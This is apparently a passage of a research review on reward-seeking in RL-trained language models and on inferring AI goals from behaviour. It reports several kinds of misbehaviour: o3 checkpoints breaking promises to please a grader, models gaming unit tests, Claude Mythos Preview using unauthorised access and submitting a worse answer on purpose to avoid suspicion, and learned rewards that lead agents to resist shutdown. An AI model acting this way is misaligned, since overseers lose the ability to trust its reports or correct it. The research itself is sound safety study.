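A simplified calculation shows how these features interact. Suppose reward-seeking begins in one run for every 1,000 without it and has a skill gap of 0.05, which closes once the agent has practised in an environment for 50 units of time. Suppose also that reward-seeking transfers fully between environments and direct skills don't transfer. The developer has 200 units of training to divide equally among the environments.

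| Number of environments | How long the gap lasts | Rise in log-odds | Share of runs with reward-seeking at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2.5 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 12.9% |
| 4 | 200 | 10 | 95.7% |

The total amount of training is the same in each row. With more environments, the agent takes longer to master any one of them directly, and the general approach keeps its lead for longer. If reward-seeking didn't transfer either, the share would be 1.2 per cent in every row.

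In the post's model, the lower the starting probability of reward-seeking, the more environments it needs to win, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Simulations in which the environments differ from one another show the same tendency if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills. Nobody had measured whether those conditions hold in real training. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that an agent that reasons about reward doesn't benefit from practice at the task itself. One commenter objects that the model gives reward-seeking no disadvantage. If thinking about the grader only adds to the work of solving the task, training might remove it.

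Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on December 3 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to help researchers test the mostly verbal arguments about why traits spread, and find and address the pressures behind misaligned traits. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models.

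The framework also predicts that, with the amount of computing held fixed, more varied training should favor strategies that work in many environments. These include both reward-seeking and general problem-solving skill, so a rise in general strategies wouldn't by itself show that agents had begun to seek reward. An experimenter could test for reward-seeking by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments with the same total computing, then giving them unfamiliar tasks where what the grader rewards differs from what the user wants, and measuring how often each copy does what the grader rewards.

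### Training without reward

All of these models take the network's starting probabilities as given, and those come mostly from training without reward. Supervised finetuning raises the probability of an answer $y^*$ written by a person or another model, by moving the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. This is the same as a policy-gradient step with an advantage of 1, except that the network didn't have to produce the answer itself.

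That exception makes a large difference for rare behavior. In the two-answer example, reinforcement learning took about 2,000 updates to raise test editing from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent. Eight demonstrations have the same effect at the same learning rate. Demonstrations of honest repair can just as quickly make editing so rare that reinforcement learning hardly ever samples it. Geodesic therefore studies the alignment of models when heavy reinforcement learning begins, after pretraining, further training on selected text and a first round of finetuning.

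The instructions given during training also affect which motives it favors. If developers know that a reward function gives high reward to hard-coded answers, they can tell the model during training that hard-coding is acceptable. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss this method, known as inoculation prompting. The same answers still get the same reward, but an agent that simply follows instructions can now get the highest reward, so training no longer works against the motive to follow instructions. Anyone forecasting from the reward function alone would miss this difference.

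Developers can also train a model on text that explains how it should behave and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested this on older Claude models. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude improved the models' behavior, and so did training on stories in which AIs behave well. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misconduct in a set of fictional scenarios fell almost to zero. Training on scenarios similar to those in the test also reduced misconduct in the test, but did not improve results in separate audits.

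## Measuring whether a model acts on what it thinks is rewarded

A coding agent that fixes a bug instead of editing the failing test may be trying to make the user's program work, or it may expect the grader to catch an edited test. These motives lead to different behavior only if the agent believes the grader rewards something the user or developer doesn't want, so more evaluations in which the grader rewards what the user wants can't distinguish them.

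Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such beliefs in versions of OpenAI's o3. They define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what a grader rewards guide its actions. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scoring program of an evaluation, or a monitor that watches a deployed model. Meinke, who supervised the project, sometimes prefers the terms "score-seeking" and "grader-sycophancy", because the model may be trying to please some imagined form of oversight without thinking specifically of training reward.

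A model can also reason about its graders without trying to please them. Researchers use the word "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. A model that writes "this is probably a test" and then does what the user asked is metagaming but not reward-seeking. If the task describes a grader, a model can seek that grader's approval without metagaming. Specification gaming requires neither metagaming nor reward-seeking, since an agent may mark every difficult test as skipped out of learned habit.

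### Why transcripts and prompts are weak evidence

The obvious place to look for reward-seeking is the model's written reasoning, where it is sometimes explicit. In one transcript, a user asks a version of o3 saved late in training for a random odd number, but stray metadata describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

But a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and what it writes often doesn't match what it does. In tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts from two o3 checkpoints. They found final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so in at least 7 per cent of transcripts the model took such an action without any written reasoning about the grader.

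An experimenter could instead state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, argues that this can sometimes detect reward-seeking but can't measure it reliably, because models are suspicious of claims in their prompts. One model took the stated preference for a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Another concluded that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so its action looked loyal to the users even though its reasoning was about the grader. A prompt-based test can therefore make the reward-seekers that are best at recognising tests look the least reward-seeking.

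### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead use finetuning to give the model the belief. They describe a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's graders reward a certain coding style. A language model extracts facts from this description and expands them into thousands of memos, news articles and academic papers. The researchers then train the model under study to predict this text. The documents describe what people or graders prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, since the model might otherwise just imitate the behavior.

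The researchers use four parties: the grader, which is a program that scores code in OpenAI's reinforcement learning; the worldwide community of developers who use language models; OpenAI's leadership; and a fictional EU law. The law serves as a control, because a model has little reason to think about it while coding. The parties differ on three matters of style with no right answer: whether to build a Python list with a list comprehension (a single compact expression) or a for-loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should catch errors or stop at once.

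For each comparison, the researchers finetune two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half about each party, with the amounts of text matched. Both then solve the same programming tasks. Let $G_f$ mean that the grader prefers feature $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ that the other party prefers its opposite. If $R$ is the share of answers with the feature, then

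$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Suppose a model used comprehensions in 60 per cent of answers before finetuning. These invented figures show the gap in three cases.

| What influences the model | Comprehensions if the grader prefers them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions if the preferences are reversed | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's preference | 80% | 40% | +40 points |
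| The users' preference | 40% | 80% | −40 points |
| Repeated mention of comprehensions | 70% | 70% | 0 |

With only one copy and documents only about the grader, comprehensions could become more common in all three cases. In the second case, the model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues saw such inferences in early experiments, where they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law prefers comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law and began to use comprehensions. In the paired design, the documents state what the opposing party wants, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

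The pairing doesn't fully remove this problem, because each set of documents covers only two parties. When the grader's preference conflicts with EU law, a model that wants to serve users may still treat that preference as the best available evidence of what users want. The comparisons with users and with OpenAI's leadership are therefore more informative about reward-seeking. The documents about one party may also be more convincing than those about another, which could bias any single gap. But this would explain a trend during training only if that difference also changed.

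A feature that already appears in 98 per cent of answers can't become much more common, however strongly the model responds. To compare features with different starting rates, the researchers therefore usually convert each rate $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, before subtracting. A rise from 98 to 99 per cent then counts as 0.70, and a rise from 50 to 60 per cent as 0.41. This keeps the measure from saturating, but it also magnifies small changes near 0 and 100 per cent.

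### Checking the method on models with known aims

The researchers first tested the method on models trained to please a known party, because nobody knows in advance which party o3 is trying to please. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favor when the grader was set against the users.

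The measure did less well on three other sets of tasks, where the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader over them on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to how that version was trained, not to the measure. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and the extra training did move the gap towards users. Their explanation is plausible, but it suggests that we should trust a change in the gap between two versions of a model more than the sign of a single gap.

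A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass by modifying the unit tests. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15 after Redwood's training. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b.

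The documents don't mention the exploits these models had learned. A narrow habit of editing tests shouldn't affect how a model builds lists, so the larger gaps suggest that the training also taught a broader tendency to satisfy graders. But the finetuning may have changed the models in other ways. After finetuning, Redwood's gpt-oss-120b edited the test file in only 2 per cent of runs, the same as the original model. It still gamed the tests, passing an impossible test in 39 per cent of runs, compared with 16 per cent for the original, mostly by writing special cases into its solution.

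### The trend during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run that trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training. These checkpoints are different from the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions. They gave these copies 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets included an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but only the style of the code counted towards the gap.

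Averaged over all 14 sets, the grader's advantage over each of the other three parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The estimated probability that a gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first rounds to 1.000 for each comparison with the grader and ranges from 0.62 to 0.98 for the other comparisons.

The rise was uneven across tasks. On short Python tasks and a task involving a broken promise, the probability of an increase was at least 0.99 in every comparison with the grader. On a set of ordinary programming exercises that the model solved as an agent, it was between 0.60 and 0.81. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the probability that the grader had gained relative to users was only 0.17, so a decrease was more likely.

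These probabilities account for chance variation in the answers but not for variation between finetuning runs. The average gap for each pair of parties is calculated from six finetuned copies per checkpoint, and all 14 sets of tasks use the same six copies. When the researchers repeated one finetuning five times on a smaller model, the rates differed by at most 6 points. But any two runs shared more than 80 per cent of their documents, and all five used an earlier version of the method, so the true variation may be larger.

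The most serious alternative explanation is that later checkpoints recall the documents more often. Suppose a model always sides with the grader when it recalls the documents and is unaffected by them otherwise. If it goes from recalling them in 1 per cent of answers to 11 per cent, the grader gap rises from 1 point to 11, even though its preference for the grader hasn't changed. The flat gaps between the other parties don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and EU law will show no gap between them however often it recalls the documents.

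Recall did increase. On the ten sets with ethical conflicts, the share of answers whose reasoning mentioned a fact from the documents rose from about 1 to 11 per cent among the longest chains of thought. Højmark and colleagues accept that this explains part of the trend. To check whether it explains the whole trend, they recalculated the gaps using only answers in which the model correctly recalled a preference and didn't misremember any. The grader gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 in each comparison. But at the early checkpoint, this filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the answers in each of those ten sets, and at most eight of the 14 sets had enough data to be included in the average. The result favors a real increase in reward-seeking, but it doesn't show how much of the trend comes from better recall.

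They also checked other explanations for the trend. It remains when they compare answers of similar length or use raw rates instead of log-odds. Every checkpoint could identify the grader's preference when asked directly. The late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one, by about the same amount for every party. They haven't tested cases where the grader's preference conflicts with Python's official style guide, which could show whether the late checkpoint favors graders in particular or anything closely connected to programming.

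### Honesty that depends on the grader

The choice of quotation marks doesn't matter much, so the researchers also taught the early and late checkpoints about a conflict over honesty. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

In the test, an agent can finish a coding task only with a file-editing tool that it isn't yet allowed to use. A supervisor will grant access if the agent promises never to use the tool. The agent can keep the promise and admit that it can't finish, or break it and complete the task. Each rate in the table comes from about 300 runs.

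| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Compared with the opposite belief, the belief that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the odds that the model broke a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late checkpoint.

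Before finetuning on documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as the copy that believed completion was rewarded. Nearly all of the gap between the two copies therefore comes from the other copy, which mostly stopped breaking promises. Perhaps the late checkpoint already assumed that graders reward completion. At the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than before finetuning. The researchers suspect that training on so many documents about honesty made the model more honest, whatever it believed about the grader. This side effect is a reason to compare the two copies with each other rather than with the original model.

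In a transcript the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considers whether the current task is a test of this and decides that it isn't, because the grader runs unit tests that an honest answer would fail. It then plans to make the promise and break it.

A second test, in which the agent must either report false figures to a regulator or face bad consequences, gave a similar result. Behavior differed little between the two beliefs at the early checkpoint but a lot at the late one. Part of this increase could again come from later checkpoints recalling these documents better.

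### No effect in Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, published on December 4, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the trend in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trend did not replicate. This is evidence against the broad claim that reinforcement learning turns every model into a reward-seeker, and it fits poorly with Meinke's view that models now tend to become reward-seekers.

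OpenAI was training a frontier model, and its reinforcement learning was probably longer and more varied than Olmo's. In the simplified model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking that starts out rare becomes dominant only if training covers enough environments, so a less varied run might not produce it.

The models may also have differed before reinforcement learning began. Olmo 3 first goes through supervised finetuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, supervised finetuning substantially increased how often the model mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. DPO then made such mentions rare, and reinforcement learning made them more common again. If DPO also made reasoning about graders rare, reinforcement learning would have had little of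 it to strengthen.

That work also compares two releases of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The later release mentions evaluation roughly twice as often. Together with vigji's result, this suggests that a model can start to talk more about being tested without doing more to please the tester, though the two projects may not have used the same checkpoints.

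The null result could also come from the method. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the finetuning was poorly set up. As a positive control, an experimenter could train a copy of Olmo to please graders and then finetune it on the same documents. If that copy showed a large gap and ordinary Olmo showed none, the null result would be much more convincing. vigji has published the code, the documents and every test output, so others can look for problems.

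### Grader awareness in Claude

In the system cards released with its models, Anthropic describes looking for related signs inside them. For Claude Opus 4.8, its researchers used a monitor that reads the network's internal activations. They found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled reinforcement-learning episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it, so searching the written reasoning would have missed these cases.

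Anthropic trained simple classifiers on Claude Fable 5's activations and found that the model internally distinguishes environments that are easy to exploit from those that aren't. This distinction became stronger over training. The researchers then changed the activations to suppress the model's representation of the grader. The model's behavior changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had some causal effect on its behavior.

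Suppressing the representation had a modest effect. According to the same system card, it mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and led to no egregious increase in misaligned behavior. Højmark and colleagues describe these findings as evidence of grader awareness rather than direct measurements of reward-seeking, since a model can detect that it is being graded without trying to score well.

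It can be hard to tell which grader a model has in mind, as another of Anthropic's examples shows. Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that only maximised its score on the task would have submitted the perfect answer. To predict what Claude did, we would have to account for the person who might check and know how likely Claude thought a check was.

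### From a gap to a forecast

We can't tell from a large grader gap whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both motives lead the model to follow the grader's preference, and the definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both. We could try to separate them using documents in which the grader still assigns scores but nobody uses them for training or for deciding which model to deploy. A model that wants approval for its own sake should still follow the grader, while one that wants to protect its influence has no reason to. But a model that follows graders out of habit would also follow the grader here. Breaking a promise to earn approval isn't tampering with the reward signal, so the o3 results don't meet Turner's conditions for a reward optimiser.

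The honesty test does show how well a simple reward-based model predicts these checkpoints' behavior. An agent that did whatever it believed the grader rewarded would break the promise in every run when it believed breaking it was rewarded, and in none when it believed keeping it was rewarded. These predictions are off by 60 and 24 percentage points for the early checkpoint, and by 13 and 9 for the late one. On this task, the reward-based model became much more accurate as training went on.

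That prediction is based on what the model believes about reward, rather than on the reward function that trained it. The two late copies had the same reinforcement learning, yet one broke the promise almost ten times as often as the other. A forecast based only on their past rewards would have given the same rate for both. To predict what a deployed model will do, a researcher would also need to know who the model thinks is scoring or monitoring it, and what it thinks they want. In an experiment, the documents largely determine these beliefs. Outside experiments, the model may be mistaken, or may believe that nobody is watching, in which case its beliefs about the grader no longer predict what it will do.

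The measure is also relative. The grader had more influence than users or the leadership, but something the researchers didn't test, such as OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave, might have more influence than any of them. The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues found that models don't always recall or apply the documents, and they suspect that this gets worse in more complex environments. More capable models may also notice that someone has planted a belief and hide how they would otherwise have acted on it.

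## Reading a reward function off behaviour

Højmark and colleagues planted a belief about the grader and measured what changed, but an observer usually has only a record of what an agent did and must infer the goal from it. Inverse reinforcement learning formalises this task. Given a policy or a set of recorded runs, it looks for the reward function that the agent was maximising. Researchers have mostly used it to learn what people want, so that a machine can help them get it, but the same methods apply to machines' goals.

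### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

There is always some reward function that makes an agent's observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and a reward for doing whatever the agent already does makes its own policy optimal. Even a stone can be described this way, as maximising a reward for lying still. Both constructions would fit any other behaviour equally well, and neither predicts what the agent will do in states where nobody has seen it act.

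A good fit is informative when the reward function has to be simple. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices, each between two options that differ in the time they take and the number of tests they pass. There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible patterns of choice. A reward function with a separate value for every option can fit any of them, but a weighted sum of time and tests passed can fit at most 40, because each choice reverses exactly twice as the pair of weights turns through a full circle. If a weighted sum fits all 20 choices, the fit is unlikely to be a coincidence. The observer can also fit the two weights to ten of the choices and test their predictions on the other ten.

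Simplicity alone isn't enough to infer what an agent wants. The observer also has to assume something about how well the agent chooses. A coding agent that edits a failing test might want the test to pass, or it might want the program to work and wrongly believe that the test is faulty. In principle, it could even always pick the worst action by its own standards. "Maximises $R$" and "minimises $-R$" are about equally simple descriptions, and they predict the same actions everywhere. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) is about this problem.

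### Different rewards, identical behavior

Even if we know that an agent chooses perfectly, its behavior leaves the reward open. Suppose a coding agent has finished a program and can either ship it at once or test it first. The three states are *untested*, *tested* and *shipped*, the run ends at *shipped*, and the discount factor is 0.9. Starting from any reward $R$, we can construct another one by adding the kind of progress bonus that leaves the optimal policies unchanged,

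$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is called potential shaping. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state that is zero in any state where a run ends. Here it is 10 for *tested* and 0 for the other two states.

| Step | $R$ | $R'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ship the untested program | 4 | 4 |
| Test the program | 0 | 9 |
| Leave the tested program waiting | 0 | −1 |
| Ship the tested program | 10 | 0 |

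Agents with rewards $R$ and $R'$ both get 9 for testing and then shipping, and 4 for shipping at once, so both test first, even though the first seems to care about shipping tested programs and the second about testing. Over a whole run, the potential of each state along the way is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves only the potential of the starting state, which lowers the return of every policy by the same amount. Each mistake therefore loses the same amount of return under both rewards, so watching an agent that sometimes makes mistakes may not distinguish them either.

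A deadline can separate $R$ from $R'$. If the run stops after one step, shipping the untested program scores higher under $R$ (4 against 0), and testing it scores higher under $R'$ (9 against 4). The equivalence fails because the run can now end in a state whose potential isn't zero. An observer who can change the agent's circumstances therefore learns more than one who only watches. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer can in principle identify an agent's goal by designing environments for it. The result assumes that the agent sees everything, maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models.

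### A small mistake about how the agent chooses

Methods for inverse reinforcement learning usually assume one of three links between reward and behaviour. The first is that the agent always chooses the best action. The second is that it is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is the value of the action and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks better ones. The third is that it maximises causal entropy, which roughly means it acts as randomly as it can while still earning a certain amount of reward. People don't fit any of these descriptions exactly.

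Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a very mild error in the assumed link between behaviour and reward can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor, for example, will misjudge how much a person values a delayed outcome. Suppose she is indifferent between 10 units of reward now and an outcome that arrives after 100 steps. If her discount factor is 0.99, the outcome is worth $10/0.99^{100}$, or about 27 units, to her when it arrives. An observer who assumes 0.98 would calculate about 75. A machine acting on that estimate would choose the outcome over 50 units arriving at the same time, and so lose about 23 units by her standards.

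Other mistakes are harmless. If a Boltzmann-rational agent has a $\beta$ of 2 and the observer assumes 1, every difference in value the observer infers is twice its true size, which doesn't change which policy is best. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly how far an agent's policy may depart from each of the standard assumptions before the inference about its reward goes wrong. To apply their results to people or language models, we would still have to find out how they depart from those assumptions.

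### Means mistaken for ends

A common mistake is to assume that someone wants a thing for its own sake when she chose it as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns from her choices. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. With some invented numbers for taste and health, both explanations fit her choice equally well.

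| | Vegetables | Ice cream | Healthier ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice enjoys vegetables and ignores health | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Alice dislikes vegetables and wants to be healthy | −1 + 5 = 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 + 5 = 8 |

If Alice is Boltzmann-rational with a $\beta$ of 1, she picks vegetables 88 per cent of the time in both rows, so the assistant can't tell the rows apart by offering her the same choice again. But it should cook more vegetables in one case and look for healthier ice cream in the other.

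In MDP terms, the assistant has confused the reward of a state with its value, which includes the rewards expected later. Marklund and colleagues show that a standard way of training reward models can cause this confusion. People compare pairs of short clips of behavior, and the method assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward. If they also consider how promising the situation is at the end of each clip, the method can learn the value function instead of the reward. This happens when every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states and there is unlimited data. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

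Even a slight mixture can be disastrous. In the main example, an agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance of reaching an intermediate state with a reward of −1. It can stay there as long as it likes or move on to the goal, which has a large reward and leads back to the common state.

Suppose the chance is 1 per cent and the goal's reward is 100. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, staying in that state earns 1 per step and making round trips earns 0.99 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

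Marklund and colleagues expect the problem when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some unrewarding but promising state is easy to stay in. They cite an agent trained on a learned reward in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Potential shaping could have rewarded the climb safely, because it gives no reward, or even a penalty, for standing still in a promising state, as in the row for the waiting program above. Marklund and colleagues' theorems about severe misalignment cover only the three-state example, and they leave a more general result to future work.

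They also describe how the confusion could make an agent avoid shutdown. If people want an agent to shut itself down, and the learned reward function rewards each step towards shutdown, the agent may stay on to keep collecting that reward. Unlike in the usual argument about instrumental convergence, the agent has no further task that it needs to survive for.

### Low error, high regret

Testing the learned reward on data held back from training catches such problems only up to a point. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the learned reward's expected error is low enough, a policy that optimises it is guaranteed to have low regret, but that for any fixed expected error, there are realistic data distributions for which the regret can still be large. The main reason is that the test measures error on the behaviour in the dataset,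 and the optimised policy may behave very differently.

Suppose 999 of every 1,000 answers in a dataset are honest and have a true reward of 0.8. The remaining one exploits the grader and has a true reward of 0. A reward model scores every honest answer correctly but gives the exploit a score of 1, so its average error is only 0.001. A policy that maximises the model's score always uses the exploit and has a regret of 0.8, the largest possible in this example.

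An average error below 0.0008 would have ruled this out, because the exploit's score would stay below 0.8 even if the whole error fell on it. But if the exploit made up only one answer in a million, the error would have to be below 0.0000008. The accuracy needed therefore depends on how often the data include the behaviour that optimisation will favour.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalises the policy for drifting from the starting network. In the example, suppose the starting network produces answers in the same proportions as the dataset, and the penalty is the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy uses the exploit in 0.7 per cent of answers, but with a weight of 0.02 this rises to 96 per cent. A strong enough penalty prevents the collapse, but it also limits how much the policy can improve in other ways.

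### Utility functions for language models

Researchers have also tried to read goals off language models directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed pairs of them to 23 language models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. The model had to answer A or B, and the researchers asked in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean and a variance. For any two outcomes, let $d$ be the first mean minus the second, and let $v$ be the sum of the two variances. The fitted probability that the model chooses the first outcome is

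$$p = F(d/\sqrt{v}),$$

with $F$ standing for the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a preference cycle, compared with the quarter expected if the models had chosen at random. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When larger models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

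The fit is not trivial, because 500 utilities have to account for far more than 500 comparisons, and Mazeika and colleagues tested it on held-out choices. These results don't show that the models act to bring about the outcomes they prefer.

The best-known result is that, by the fitted utilities, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve $a \ln N + b$ to the utility of saving $N$ lives. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$. A gap of 0.23 between $b_1$ and $b_2$ gives a rate of 1.3 if $a$ is 1, and a rate of 10 if $a$ is 0.1. A high rate can therefore come from a strong bias towards one country or from utilities that barely rise with the number of lives saved.

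### Whether the preferences survive a change of question

The exchange rates also depend on forcing the model to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and the model consistently valued them equally. Without the midpoint, it ranked lives in some countries above those in others. Both results could be accurate if GPT-4o has a slight leaning that shows only when it has to choose. But a slight leaning is poor evidence that the model would sacrifice ten people for one.

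In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. They made one ranking from what the model said in the abstract and another from what it chose in 3,000 dilemmas, then correlated the two. Models allowed to answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions did so 48 to 100 per cent of the time. Leaving those answers out raised the correlation, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for one large Llama model. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below, because few clear choices remained. A model's measured consistency can therefore depend heavily on which replies it is allowed to give.

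Irrelevant details can also affect a model's choices. Palmer (2025), in a Federal Reserve paper, reports that most models split money equally in simple allocation games, but that hiding the social context moves them towards maximising the payoff. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes being coherent about the economic content of a choice from being unaffected by features with no economic relevance. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents every pair of moral violations in both orders because language models often favour an option for its position.

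In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) change the content instead. They argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that real values should extend to new cases. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. After checking, they kept 100 of these seven-version series and compared each version with the same 30 other statements. A model should never choose a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one.

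On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of the comparisons met this standard. But when the models saw two versions together, they picked the more attractive one 97 per cent of the time. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering raised its score from 41 to 59 per cent. Larger models were not always more consistent than smaller ones in the same family.

The standard is strict, because one small dip among seven points is enough to fail it. A statement's place on its ladder still helped to predict held-out choices, so the models weren't choosing at random. The standard is also lenient, because a model passes if its choices don't change at all. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80 per cent, but its average curve was notably flat, so some of its passes may come from comparisons where changing the statement made no difference.

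### Whether they predict what a model does

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured how five frontier models ranked 72 entities that people might donate to. In separate conversations, when a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' advice followed these preferences almost exactly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused such requests more often when they involved entities the models liked less.

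The preferences had little effect on how well the models worked. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would lead to a donation. Two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity would benefit, by less than one percentage point. One showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear effect. In longer tasks with tools there was no significant difference, although the experiment was too small to detect a slight one. Asking for advice about donations is nearly the same as asking the question used to measure the preferences, so the strong correlations show only that the preferences extend to similar questions.

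*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested the longer step with seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices between outcomes. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Judges who didn't know the promised outcome compared entries written for outcomes the model ranked high with entries written for outcomes it ranked low.

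| What changed in the prompt | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make an effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

*(Ties excluded. A change with no effect would give 50 per cent.)*

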